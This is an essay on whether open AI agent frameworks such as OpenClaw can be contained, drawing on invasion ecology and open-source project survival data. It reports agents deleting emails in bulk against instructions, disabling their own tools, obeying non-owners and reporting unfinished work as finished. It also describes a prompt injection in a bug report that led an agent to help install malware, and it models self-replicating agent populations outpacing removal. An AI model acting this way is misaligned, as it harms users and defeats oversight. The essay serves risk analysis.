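# Can openly released AI agent frameworks be contained once they spread?

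## What is an open agent framework, and what would it mean to contain one?

An open agent framework is publicly released software that gives a language model tools, memory and a schedule, so the model can act on a computer for long periods instead of only answering questions. Anyone may download, change and share it. The best-known example is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published in November 2025. Within a year, it had tens of thousands of separate copies on the code-hosting site GitHub.

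Whether anyone could still withdraw or control such software depends on what has spread. An agent's code does nothing until someone runs it. Once running, an agent can send email, run programs and spend money, and if it can set up other agents, it might multiply. Biologists have spent decades measuring when newly arrived species die out, become established or are removed by people, and software engineers have records of withdrawing code and clearing infected machines. To apply either body of evidence to agents, we need to know what an agent consists of and what would count as getting rid of one.

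### The parts of an agent

The language model supplies the reasoning. By itself, it only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send a message. OpenClaw lets the user choose the model. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave twenty researchers two weeks to try to break a small group of OpenClaw agents. Two of the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a proprietary model from Anthropic, and four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without its maker's permission.

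The core of that framework is a gateway, a program that runs continuously on the host machine and connects the model to messaging apps, stored memory, tools and timers. When a message arrives over Discord or WhatsApp, the gateway puts it in a longer prompt and sends that to the model, which replies with text or a request to use a tool, such as a web browser or the command line. The gateway carries out any request and returns the result to the model, repeating this until the model makes no more requests.

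Timers can start this process without anyone typing a message. By default, the gateway prompts the model every 30 minutes to work through a checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing on the list needs attention, the model returns a fixed phrase, which the gateway discards. Otherwise, the agent might answer an e-mail, run a script or message its owner. Owners can also schedule jobs for particular times, such as a briefing at seven every morning.

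A folder of plain-text identity files makes one agent different from another. Bau Lab's *Self-Adapting AI Agents on OpenClaw*, a guide from the Northeastern University group that took part in the experiment, describes each file. SOUL.md holds the agent's character and values, AGENTS.md its operating rules, and MEMORY.md what it has kept from earlier sessions. Dated logs hold the raw record of each day, and other files describe the user and the local tools. The model itself retains nothing between sessions, but these files supply its context, so it can pick up where the last session stopped. The agent can rewrite any of these files, including its own instructions.

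An agent is easier to move to another computer than a large model is, because only its folder of identity files has to be copied. Everything else it needs can be downloaded for free or rented. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on how such agents might spread, puts the folder at about 50 kilobytes, or some 8,000 words of English. A large model's parameters take up about a terabyte. On a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, the identity files would upload in about a twentieth of a second and the parameters in a little over nine days.

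An agent also needs a computer to run on, which can be a laptop, a spare desktop or a rented server. Shapira and colleagues put each of their agents on an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a larger one) with 20 gigabytes of storage. This was a sensible precaution because an OpenClaw installation on a personal machine can by default reach every file, password and service on it.

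An owner who uses a commercial model pays for it by subscription or per request, and one who rents a server pays for that too. According to *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026), the installer now starts from whatever a new user already has, such as a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, an access key or a model stored on the computer itself. The last option makes containment harder, because when someone runs an open-weight model on a home computer, no model company or hosting company can cut the agent off.

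These features did not make the early agents very independent. Those in *Agents of Chaos* seldom used their timers to pursue a goal unprompted, and they kept asking their owners for detailed instructions even when told to act alone. One agent, asked to check e-mail and respond when appropriate, needed days of correction because it kept replying to messages it had already answered. The experiment dates from February 2026, though, and both the models and the framework have changed since.

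### OpenClaw's first year

The software began as a weekend project called Warelay. It went by CLAWDIS in December and Clawdbot in early January, then became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later. Trademark pressure forced the change to Moltbot, according to *The Lobster in the Machine*, a United Nations University commentary. Public interest surged around the same time, and the project gained 60,000 GitHub stars in 72 hours. Some of the attention went to Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post.

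A GitHub star is a bookmark, which shows interest but not use. A fork matters more for containment because it is a separate copy of the code that its holder can change and republish. On 15 February 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) noted that OpenClaw had 196,000 stars and 10,000 commits (recorded changes to the code) from 600 contributors. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives 51,000 forks by the middle of March. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) gives about 388,000 stars, 81,000 forks and more than 80,000 commits as of 26 August.

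Much of the copying happened early. OpenClaw reached half of its August star count within twelve weeks of the first commit, and more than 60% of its August fork count within four months. A decision in spring about whether the code should circulate would have come after some 50,000 copies had already been made.

Steinberger took a job at OpenAI in February, and in July 2026 OpenClaw announced that it had become a non-profit foundation with paid staff. The foundation promised to keep the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and republish it. Large companies now build on that code. Microsoft's always-on assistant, Scout, uses it, and the chipmaker NVIDIA offers a single command that installs OpenClaw and open models on a user's own hardware.

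Version 2.0 followed on 30 August, the work of 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project. Releases continued into the autumn, and the notes for one of them, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), list full backups among the additions. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026) reported that by the project's first anniversary its chief architect, Vincent Koc, was seeking corporate customers. OpenClaw also now has a competitor. ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026) describes the six-month rise of Hermes Agent, a framework from the company Nous Research that OpenClaw's users could switch to if OpenClaw disappeared.

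### What users gain, and why others want it contained

Much of what people do with OpenClaw is mundane. Rudolph describes one agent that watches a parent's inbox for school e-mails and sends an alert when homework is due, and another that finds an old receipt to tell a brother which iPad the user bought for their father. Others rely on it more heavily. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a security firm's list of testimonials, including developers who build websites from their phones while putting babies to sleep. People with no programming background have used agents to write fixes for OpenClaw itself, and the maintainers told GitHub that a good share of the first-time contributions they accepted came from such people. OpenClaw also has a political appeal because the agent runs on the user's own machine and no single company controls it.

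The same access makes mistakes more harmful. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, told her agent to confirm before acting, then watched it delete emails from her inbox in bulk. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent disabled its own email client to protect a secret a stranger had told it. Other agents in the paper obeyed people who were not their owners, or reported unfinished jobs as finished. Security researchers have also found hundreds of installations exposed to the open internet, and some companies and governments have banned the software from their machines.

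Unlike Yue, users of Cline, an AI coding assistant, got OpenClaw without choosing to install it. As Krebs on Security recounts, an attacker filed a bug report with Cline in January whose title contained a hidden instruction, and an automated agent that sorted the reports followed it. The attacker then exploited further flaws to slip a malicious package into an official release, which installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of machines.

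*Personality Self-Replicators* looks further ahead, to agents that persist without an owner and sustain themselves through scams, spam and other people's computing power. It compares them to computer viruses, which do real and lasting harm but don't threaten civilisation. That comparison seems fair for the kind of agent it describes, though the essay also predicts that the danger will grow as models improve.

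There is a strong case for removing OpenClaw from the Cline users' machines, but a weak one for removing it from the machine of the parent with the school e-mails. The two installations look much alike from a distance. Few people defend a weed, but most people who run OpenClaw chose it, and they will resist any measure that doesn't distinguish their agent from an unwanted one.

### Three populations to count

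OpenClaw's spread involves three overlapping populations: copies of the code, running agents, and agents that start other agents. Every agent that starts others is a running agent, and every running agent contains a copy of the code, but a copy of the code may never run.

People create copies of the code by forking the repository, downloading it or backing it up. Each copy lasts until someone deletes it or the disk fails. It can sit on any storage device and needs no upkeep there. The 81,000 forks are a minimum count, since they leave out downloads to private machines. Losing copies matters little, because one surviving copy is enough to make any number of new ones.

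To create a running agent, a person or program has to install the framework, connect it to a model and start it. In July 2026 OpenClaw reported 4.5 million new "claws" a week. The announcement did not define a new claw or say how many agents stop, so it doesn't establish how many are running at any moment. If the rate of new agents holds steady, the number running equals the weekly rate multiplied by the average lifetime in weeks. That would be about 640,000 agents if they last a day on average, and 45 million if they last ten weeks. People often try a new program once and forget it, so the lower figure is not unreasonable.

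Moltbook doesn't provide a better count of running agents. It had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening, but an account can remain after its agent has stopped running. It was also hard to tell which posts came from agents acting alone and which came from people.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent has really been stopped. The AI Corner retells a story of Steinberger's from early January 2026. He had spent the night watching strangers on Discord try to hack his agent. At seven in the morning he pressed Control-C, the key combination that stops a program, and went to bed. But weeks earlier he had set up a background service to restart the agent whenever it stopped, and the agent was running again before he reached the bedroom. He woke ten hours later to about 800 messages. Nothing had gone wrong, but the agent had been talking to strangers all that time while its creator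 believed he had switched it off.

As a workable rule, a running agent is dead when its process has stopped and no software will restart it. Its identity files may survive on the disk or in a backup. They do nothing by themselves, but someone can use them to restart the same agent. An agent is in a similar state when its model provider closes the owner's account, since the owner can connect the same files to a different model.

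A running agent needs a machine with power and a network connection, a model it can reach, and the passwords and accounts that let it do anything useful. In most arrangements, someone also has to keep paying for it. Someone could intervene at any of these points, so running agents are easier to reduce in number than copies of the code.

When agents start further agents, a new agent counts as a birth only if another agent does the work of setting it up. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives a harmless example. Alice creates an agent named BobClaw and tells it to copy itself to a cloud hosting company. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her account to rent a server, downloads OpenClaw there, copies its identity files across and starts the new installation. Two agents now run with the same character and aims. They count as two because each can keep working after the other stops.

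Alice gave the order, so the example shows how copying works but does not show independence. A somewhat similar real case is Flux, an agent at the Bau Lab that came out of a conversation with another agent, Ash, instead of being set up by a person as usual. Unlike BobClaw, Flux had a new identity rather than a duplicated one.

An agent of this kind stops the way any running agent does, but its lineage ends only when the last descendant has stopped. To keep its lineage going, it needs a way to get the next machine: a hosting account, a stored credit card or one of the free servers that several companies offer. It is more likely to survive if nobody is paying attention. Whether such agents could replace their losses without human help depends on their abilities and income, which star counts don't measure.

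### The stages of an invasion

Biologists who study invasive species divide an invasion into four stages: transport, introduction, establishment and spread. A beetle is transported when it crosses an ocean in a packing crate, and introduced when it gets out. It is established once its descendants keep up their numbers without new arrivals, and it spreads when they move out from the place where it landed. A species can fail at any stage. The table below shows what each stage means for each of the three populations, and which stage each had reached in late 2026.

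| Stage | Copies of the code | Running agents | Agents that start further agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | The maker publishes the code | A user downloads the framework | An agent's files reach another machine |
| Introduction | Other people hold copies | A user connects a model and starts the agent | An agent starts the new installation |
| Establishment | Copying goes on without the maker | Numbers hold up without people installing more | Each agent starts at least one successor, on average, before it stops |
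| Spread | Copies turn up on many sites and machines | Self-sustaining numbers reach new networks | Lines of descent reach new hosts |
| Reached by late 2026 | Spread | Introduction, on a vast scale | Introduction, in isolated cases |

Millions of agents start running every week, but they belong at the introduction stage because people start them. Similarly, a bedding plant that gardeners buy by the million each spring can be in every street in a city without being established there, because it would be gone in a year or two if garden centres stopped selling it.

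If people install OpenClaw because they have seen a friend's agent at work, their enthusiasm can be counted as part of how the software reproduces. By that count, running agents became established in early 2026. This describes how the fashion grew, but for containment it is more useful to call a population established only if it renews itself without people choosing to install more copies, because such a population will not shrink when prices, laws or tastes change those choices.

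### Four things containment could mean

In ordinary speech, "containing" software can mean anything from deleting it to monitoring it. People who manage invasive species and product failures use narrower terms for goals that differ in cost and chance of success.

Recall means withdrawing something already released, whether its maker does so or an authority orders it. Recalling the poisoned Cline release would mean taking it off the download servers so that nobody else installed it. This would not remove the unwanted agent from machines that already had it.

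Eradication goes further and means removing every individual from a defined area, with no return. In the Cline case, it would mean deleting the unwanted OpenClaw from all the thousands of affected machines and closing the hole it came through. The area can be small, so a company can eradicate OpenClaw from its own laptops while the software remains widespread everywhere else. The hard part is preventing a return. In 2021, police forces from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a widespread malicious program, and made arrests. Within a year, as *Personality Self-Replicators* notes, Emotet was spreading again.

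Containment in the narrow sense lets the agents keep running but holds them inside a boundary. Shapira and colleagues, for example, confined their agents to isolated virtual machines, where the agents could install programs and damage their own environments but could not reach the researchers' personal computers. The researchers deliberately left gaps in the boundary by letting the agents use e-mail and Discord, and any useful agent will need similar gaps.

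Suppression means keeping numbers or harm low indefinitely, without trying to remove the problem or confine it within boundaries. E-mail companies, for example, have not got rid of spammers and do not expect to, but they pay year after year to update filters that keep most spam out of sight.

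## How many releases does a newcomer need to become established?

Most species that people carry to a new region die out there. The number of individuals released is one of the best predictors of which species survive, and a few dozen can be enough. Agent frameworks follow this rule only in part. If they followed it fully, a regulator who kept releases few would have a fair chance of stopping a framework before it became established. But almost nothing that kills a small group of animals affects a stored copy of a program, although a project that needs people to maintain it is more vulnerable.

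### Counting releases

Biologists use the term propagules for individuals that might found a new population, such as seeds in a shipment of grain or a pair of escaped parrots. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) defines propagule size as the number of individuals in a single release and propagule number as the number of separate releases. Propagule pressure combines the two. If a dealer frees 20 parrots on each of five occasions, the propagule size is 20, the propagule number is five and the propagule pressure is 100 birds.

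### Why small groups die out

Luck matters more in a small group. Suppose a pair of birds raises four chicks and then dies. There is a one-in-eight chance that all four are the same sex, which would end the population. With 20 chicks, the chance falls to about one in half a million. *Expanding the Propagule Pressure Concept to Understand the Impact of Biological Invasions* (Ricciardi, Jones and colleagues, 2011) lists other risks to small populations, which are extreme weather, inbreeding and the difficulty of finding mates or food when few others are around. Biologists call it an Allee effect when individuals do better in larger populations, and agents that depended on one another to stay running could show one too.

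A large release protects better against bad luck in births and deaths than against bad weather, because a hard winter can kill every individual at once. In the simulated plant populations of *Pace and parity predict the short‐term persistence of small plant populations*, the same increase in founding numbers cut the odds of extinction by 78% when the only threat was chance births and deaths, and by 68% when the only threat was bad years.

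Spreading releases over several years reduces the risk that bad weather wipes out all the newcomers. If half of all winters kill every newcomer, a hundred birds released in one autumn have at most a 50% chance of leaving any survivors in spring. If ten groups of ten are released in different years, the chance that every group meets a fatal first winter is only 1 in 1,024, although each small group is more likely than the large one to fail for some other reason. Later arrivals can also replenish a dwindling population.

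Some small groups die out long after they seem established. *Time-lag in extinction dynamics in experimental populations* describes a laboratory experiment in which populations that began with five or fewer females died out much more often than those that began with more, but only in small habitats. Most extinctions came in the third generation or later, after the populations had grown as large as their habitat allowed.

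### What the measurements show

Cassey's team reviewed about 3,000 papers and kept the 56 studies that tested statistically whether larger releases were more likely to become established. These contained 96 comparisons covering plants, invertebrates and vertebrates. The mean effect, a correlation on a transformed scale, was 0.47, with a 95% credible interval (the range that very probably contains the true value) of 0.34 to 0.59. That mean corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.44, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Larger releases were clearly more likely to become established, though many large ones failed and many small ones succeeded.

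The effect was weaker for plants, perhaps because many can reproduce without a partner. It was also weaker in analyses that controlled for other variables, such as how many young a species has each year. It was about the same in local experiments as in worldwide surveys, and the team found no sign that journals had favoured positive results.

Eleven of the studies were experiments with usable raw data. In each, researchers set up many populations with different numbers of founders and counted how many survived a fixed period of more than one generation. Across these experiments, a tenfold larger release multiplied the odds of establishment (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 11.1, with an interval of 7.0 to 18.5.

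For example, suppose ten founders have a 30% chance of establishing a population. Their odds are 0.30 divided by 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 11.1 gives about 4.8 for 100 founders, which is a chance of about 83%. The ends of the interval would give 75% and 89%. Another tenfold increase, to 1,000 founders, would only raise the chance to 98%.

Most of the increase in a species' chance of becoming established comes between 10 and 100 released individuals, which Cassey and colleagues identify as the critical range. They advise cutting releases to single figures or, preferably, to zero, since only zero guarantees that the species won't become established.

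### A formula for independent founders

A simple model explains why the chance of success rises quickly and then levels off. Suppose each founder has a chance *q* of starting a lasting line of descendants, whatever happens to the others. All *N* founders fail with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

If each founder has a 5% chance of success (*q* = 0.05), the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten founders and 99% with 100. It takes 14 founders to raise that chance above 50%.

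Real founders seldom succeed or fail independently. They face the same winters, and an animal that needs a mate can't start a population alone. Some places are also unsuitable for a species however many individuals arrive. If only 60% of release sites are suitable, even very large releases will succeed no more than 60% of the time.

The number of founders needed depends on the surroundings. Saccaggi, Wilson and Terblanche (2021) found this with laboratory fruit flies in *Propagule pressure helps overcome adverse environmental conditions during population establishment*. Temperature affected survival more than anything else they varied. At the best temperature, the number of founders hardly mattered. At adverse temperatures, larger groups did better, and much more so in the cold than in the heat. Adding the flies in several batches helped them in the cold but harmed them in the heat.

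### The dispute over birds

Birds have some of the best historical release records of any animal group. Moulton and Cropper (2019), in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, used 832 of these records to argue that biologists have greatly exaggerated the importance of how many birds are released. Releases of 2 to 10 birds succeeded 28% of the time and releases of 11 to 100 birds 34% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the smallest releases, two birds did about as well as ten. They also sorted all the records into 38 classes by release size and again found no significant relationship between size and success.

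Moulton and Cropper also distrust the totals. Historical records often give only the number of birds released overall, and people sometimes kept releasing a species after it had become established, to give hunters more to shoot. The database lists 4,114,235 common pheasants released, and a total that large may be a result of success. Moulton and Cropper put more weight on the species and the place. In earlier work, they found that 13 of 17 game bird species had failed in every release in the continental United States, but ten of those 13 had succeeded elsewhere.

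A reply, *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* (2020), reanalyses the same 832 records and reaches the opposite conclusion. Success follows an S-shaped curve, so comparing releases of two birds with releases of ten covers only the flat bottom of the curve, where nearly all releases have poor prospects. The analysis by size class also did not properly account for the uneven number of releases in each class, with 227 in one and only four in some others.

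With the weighting corrected, a tenfold larger release multiplied the odds of success by about 1.3. Using the actual size of each release instead of its size class raised the figure to 1.4, and allowing for the kind of bird and the location raised it to 2.6. The last adjustment matters so much because people released game birds in very large numbers, and these birds tend to fail. The effect shows in Moulton and Cropper's own counts, where about half of the releases of 101 to 1,000 birds succeeded but only 40% of the larger ones did.

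The reply responds to the pheasant example by citing earlier research on species that people released only once. The number of founders still predicted whether those species became established, so later releases can't be the whole explanation. Later releases can't explain the results of the laboratory experiments either.

Founding numbers do affect outcomes, then, and Moulton and Cropper were wrong to conclude that the bird records don't show this. But they were right that founding numbers are only one factor. In the reanalysis, founding numbers explained about an eighth of the variation in outcomes, while founding numbers, kind of bird and location together explained nearly half.

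The effect is also much smaller in the bird records than in the experiments. If ten birds have a 30% chance of becoming established, multiplying the odds by 2.6 gives 100 birds a 53% chance instead of 83%. The raw counts show no sign of a sharp threshold between 10 and 100. The advice to keep releases in single figures also looks optimistic for birds, because 18 of the 67 releases of two birds succeeded. The range of 10 to 100 is a useful but rough guide for animals in reasonably suitable conditions.

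### Stored copies don't need company

A program on a disk faces none of these dangers. It doesn't age or need a mate, and other copies nearby don't help keep it intact. Deletions and disk failures matter only if they destroy every copy.

The founder formula still works here if *q* is the chance that a copy survives. A realistic *q* might be 0.05 for an animal, but it could easily be 0.5 or more for a file over a few years. The table below compares the chance of success for different numbers of founders or copies. The first two rows assume a 30% chance of success with ten individuals.

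| | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory populations (odds × 11.1 per tenfold increase) | 30% | 83% | 98% |
| Introduced birds (odds × 2.6 per tenfold increase) | 30% | 53% | 74% |
| Independent founders, *q* = 0.05 | 40% | 99% | Over 99.99% |
| Stored copies, half of them lost | 99.9% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

OpenClaw had about 87,800 forks in mid-November 2026, according to Trendshift's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026). If each fork had a one-in-10,000 chance of surviving a purge, about nine would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about one in 6,500.

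That calculation treats the forks as independent, but GitHub hosts them all and could remove them together. On the other hand, the official count misses private downloads. *Forking Without Clicking* compares several definitions of a fork and confirms that the count also misses a significant number of copies on GitHub itself.

The range of 10 to 100 therefore doesn't apply to stored code. Whether such code becomes established depends on someone eventually wanting to use a surviving copy.

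Abandoned software projects are sometimes revived. In *Beyond the Grave*, Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026) studied 12,570 scientific software projects that looked abandoned because nobody had changed the code for six months. Of these, 2,984 were later changed, though some had never really stopped. The researchers had students trace the histories of 750, favouring the better-known ones. They found 36 that had resumed after a long gap, typically more than 16 months, and all 36 were still active in April 2025.

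Only 28% of the 750 projects made a sustained recovery, while 32% recovered and then declined again. In another 11.5%, the apparent revival was only automated activity or a burst of five or fewer changes. Projects that made sustained recoveries had usually been quiet for about three months, compared with nine months for those that didn't recover.

### Maintained projects depend on people

An agent framework left on a disk for two years may no longer work, because the models, messaging apps and software libraries it connects to will have changed. Somebody has to keep it up to date, so a project can die out, like a biological population, when too few people take part.

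*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) examined 36,464 GitHub projects, each with at least ten contributors. In almost 90% of them, all the core developers, the people whose departure would put the project at risk, had stopped contributing for at least a year. Only 27% of those projects found a new core developer. Most had depended on a single person.

Popular projects fare better. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) studied 1,932 popular projects in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* and found that 16% had lost their core developers. New core developers rescued 41% of those projects.

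Popularity doesn't guarantee survival, though. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) followed 28 tools for testing whether machine-learning systems cope with difficult or hostile inputs. By January 2026, only five were still active. One of the inactive tools, CleverHans, had more than 6,400 stars. They estimate that half of such projects become inactive within about 3.4 years and that 30% last five years. The sample is small and mostly academic, so a consumer product like OpenClaw may well last longer.

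When a project in Nourry and colleagues' data recovered from losing its core team, a single new developer was enough in 96% of cases, so these figures don't point to a minimum of 10 or 100 developers. The number of people who might become that developer probably matters more. To take an invented figure, if each contributor had a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking over after the maintainers left, a project with ten contributors would have a 1% chance of rescue, and OpenClaw, with 2,390, would have a 91% chance. In the data, the projects that recovered did tend to have more contributors than those that didn't.

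Contributors can also all leave for the same reason. In *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, Coelho and Valente (2017) collected explanations from the maintainers of 104 popular projects that had failed. The most common explanation was that a competitor had replaced the project (27 cases), and another 20 projects had become obsolete. Lack of time and lack of interest accounted for 18 each. A large community can replace a maintainer who is tired or busy, but its size helps little once everyone prefers a competing project.

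Having many forks doesn't make a maintained successor likely either. The failed projects in that study had a median of 400 forks, but for three-quarters of them, the most popular fork had at most 13 stars. Two projects were striking exceptions. A rewritten audio player attracted 70 contributors, and Google took over a tool for Android programmers, and the new version gained more than 6,000 stars.

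Most people fork a project to propose a change, keep a backup or bookmark the page, not to run a rival. In *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020) identified 15,306 hard forks on GitHub, meaning copies that split off into separate development. At the time, more than 114,000 projects had over 50 forks each, so hard forks made up well under 1% of all forks. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024) also describes hard forks as relatively rare.

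Once a fork has its own developers, its prospects are much better. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 220 forked projects. Both the original and the fork survived in 44% of cases, only the fork died in 30%, only the original died in 14%, and both failed in 9%. But the survey took its examples from Wikipedia, so it left out most little-known forks.

In the months to late April 2026, OpenClaw went from one maintainer to more than 1,800 contributors, according to *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying AI agents. Four offshoots, NanoClaw, ZeroClaw, PicoClaw and Nanobot, appeared within two weeks in February. ZeroClaw is written in a different programming language from OpenClaw, so it can't be a straightforward copy, and withdrawing OpenClaw's code would not remove it. ZeroClaw has about 33,400 stars.

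Work on OpenClaw itself has also continued. *After the Party* (2026) records that monthly commits rose from 2,151 in December 2025 to 16,832 in May 2026, then fell to 7,124 in June. The drop does not seem to have started a lasting decline, since Trendshift counts 31,660 accepted changes in the 61 days to 15 November.

Projects may also need fewer people now that agents can write some of the fixes. Most of the survival data come from before this was practical. One enthusiast with a capable coding agent might be able to maintain a framework that once needed a small team.

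### What limiting releases can achieve

Cassey and colleagues' target of single figures or zero makes sense for animals because a small release often fails, but the target for published code would have to be zero. Cutting OpenClaw's forks by 99%, from about 88,000 to 880, would make almost no difference to whether the code survived.

Limiting access to a framework is far more useful before publication. Suppose a company shares an unreleased framework with outside testers, and each has a 2% chance of leaking it. With 50 testers, the chance of at least one leak is 64%. With ten it is 18%, and with five it is about 10%. After a leak, the number of original testers no longer matters.

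Stopping further releases of software that is already public has a slower effect. Ricciardi and colleagues describe European green crabs that had long lived on the Atlantic coast of North America. After new arrivals in ships' ballast water added genetic variety, the crabs spread north into water that had seemed too cold for them. Similarly, a new version of an agent framework can run in more places if it adds support for another model or operating system. Without new versions, the existing copies would gradually become harder to use, but someone else would probably start publishing updates, especially for a project as popular as OpenClaw.

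Reducing the number of installations is worthwhile even if the code survives. If each agent has some chance of deleting its owner's email, halving the number of agents should roughly halve the number of deleted inboxes. The benefit starts with the first installation avoided and doesn't depend on getting below a critical number.

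## When can a population of agents grow by its own efforts?

Agents that start other agents might have a critical number, a population size above which they can grow without human help. If they gain by working together, a group below that number could dwindle while a larger group of the same agents grew. Agents that people install one at a time have no critical number. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) work out where the critical number would fall. Agents have already copied themselves between machines in laboratories, but by early December 2026 nobody had publicly confirmed a self-sustaining population anywhere else.

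### The strong Allee effect

In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen exposed goldfish to toxic colloidal silver. Fish in a group survived longer than fish kept alone. Observations like this led to the idea of the Allee effect, the advantage of belonging to a larger group.

The effect is weak if small populations still grow, only more slowly, and strong if they shrink. Suppose the seabirds in a colony drive off predators together, and one adult in ten dies each year. A colony of 20 loses two adults, and if predators take most of its chicks, perhaps only one survives to replace them. A colony of 200 loses 20 adults but defends its nests better and raises 30 chicks. The critical population size, where gains and losses balance, is somewhere between the two. A colony smaller than this declines until it disappears, while a larger one grows until food or nesting space runs short.

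### Agents that work alone

Crawley and Tanaka define a member of the population as any active AI system that can help add others. A stored copy of a model doesn't count, and a controller with several subagents counts as one member if they act as a single system. Members can add to the population by starting new agents or recruiting agents that are already running.

The model divides time into intervals, each long enough for one attempt to add agents. It uses these symbols:

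| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *N* | Number of agents |
| τ (tau) | Average length of an attempt, and so of an interval |
| μ (mu) | Share of agents that stop during an interval |
| κ (kappa) | New agents per existing agent after a success |
| *q* | Chance that one agent's separate attempt succeeds |
| *p*(*N*) | Chance that a joint attempt by *N* agents succeeds |
| *N*₀ and *p*₀ | Size of a group that someone has tested, and its chance of success |
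| β (beta) | Collaboration gain, which sets how quickly failures become rarer as the group grows |

When every agent works alone, the population gains κ*qN* agents in an interval and loses μ*N*. Its rate of change, d*N*/d*t*, follows from

τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*(κ*q* − μ)

The population grows if the success rate, *q*, is greater than the break-even rate, μ/κ. Suppose 10% of agents stop in each interval (μ = 0.10) and a successful attempt leaves a new working agent half the time (κ = 0.50). The break-even rate is then 20%. If attempts succeed only 15% of the time, 1,000 agents gain 75 and lose 100, while ten agents gain 0.75 and lose one. Both populations shrink by 2.5%, so starting with more agents doesn't prevent the decline.

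### Agents that work together

Now suppose the agents make one joint attempt in each interval, and a success adds κ*N* agents. The equation becomes

τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*[κ*p*(*N*) − μ]

The population grows if *p*(*N*) exceeds μ/κ. The break-even rate is the same as before, but the chance of success can now rise with the number of agents. A group might therefore pass the break-even rate by getting larger, even if no individual agent improves.

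Crawley and Tanaka estimate how quickly the chance of success rises by treating an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. If each step offers *B* options on average, searching one step deeper takes about *B* times as much work. They also assume that each extra step of depth multiplies the chance of failure by a constant factor, e^−ρ, where a larger ρ (rho) means the extra depth helps more.

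Multiplying the work by *B* therefore multiplies the chance of failure by e^−ρ. This makes the chance of failure proportional to the amount of work raised to the power −β, where β = ρ/ln *B* and ln is the natural logarithm. If the agents pool their work without waste, twice as many agents do twice as much of it, and the chance of success is

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^−β

Setting this equal to μ/κ and solving for *N* gives

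critical population size = *N*₀ × [(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

The formula applies only if κ is greater than μ. Otherwise, losses would match or exceed gains even if every attempt succeeded.

### A worked example

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that their joint attempts succeed 10% of the time. The break-even rate is 20% and β is 0.035. The critical population size is

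16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

Doubling the group reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4% of its previous value. The chance is 90% with 16 agents, 87.8% with 32, 81.7% with 256 and just below 80% with 512.

The table below shows what this means for populations of different sizes if μ is 0.10 and κ is 0.50. These values are invented, but their ratio matches the example.

| Agents | Chance of success | Average gain per interval | Average loss per interval |
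|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 15.6% | 7.8 | 10 |
| 463 | 20.0% | 46 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 111 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | 1,408 | 1,000 |

Growth is slow just above the critical size. A population of 1,000 grows by about 1% per interval, and one of 10,000 by about 4%.

A laboratory that tested only 16 of these agents would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that any number was safe. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on security tasks cover groups of no more than 16. Crawley and Tanaka want laboratories to increase the number of agents gradually in controlled conditions, measure how the chance of success changes, and repeat the estimate for each new generation of models.

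### What faster removal would achieve

Defenders can raise the break-even rate by removing agents faster or by making each success less productive. If μ/κ rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the critical size becomes

16 × (0.90/0.75)^(1/0.035) ≈ 2,900

With the values in the table, this would mean stopping 12.5% of agents per interval instead of 10%, or reducing κ from 0.50 to 0.40. Either change would make a growing population of 1,000 shrink. Defenders wouldn't have to find every agent, because the remaining agents would fail to replace their losses. Raising the break-even rate to 0.30 would increase the critical size to about 21,000.

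Better models, by contrast, lower the critical size. If an improved model raised the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 15%, the critical size would fall from 463 to about 90 at the original break-even rate. Even at the higher break-even rate of 0.25, it would be only about 570, so one model improvement could cancel most of the defenders' work.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The model assumes that a success adds agents in proportion to the number already running. This is reasonable if the agents gain access to something large, such as a company's cloud account, where each of them can start another, but less so if they gain only a single server. Suppose every success added eight agents, whatever the size of the group. If 10% of agents stopped in each interval, the group could not grow beyond 80, even if every attempt succeeded.

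Losses may not stay constant either. A hundred thousand unauthorised agents would attract more attention than a hundred. In the example, the chance of success rises by only about two percentage points each time the population doubles. If the break-even rate rose by one point with each doubling beyond 16 agents, the critical size would be about 30,000, and if it rose by two points, no population would grow. A large outbreak might instead overwhelm the people trying to stop it, and losses would then fall as numbers rose.

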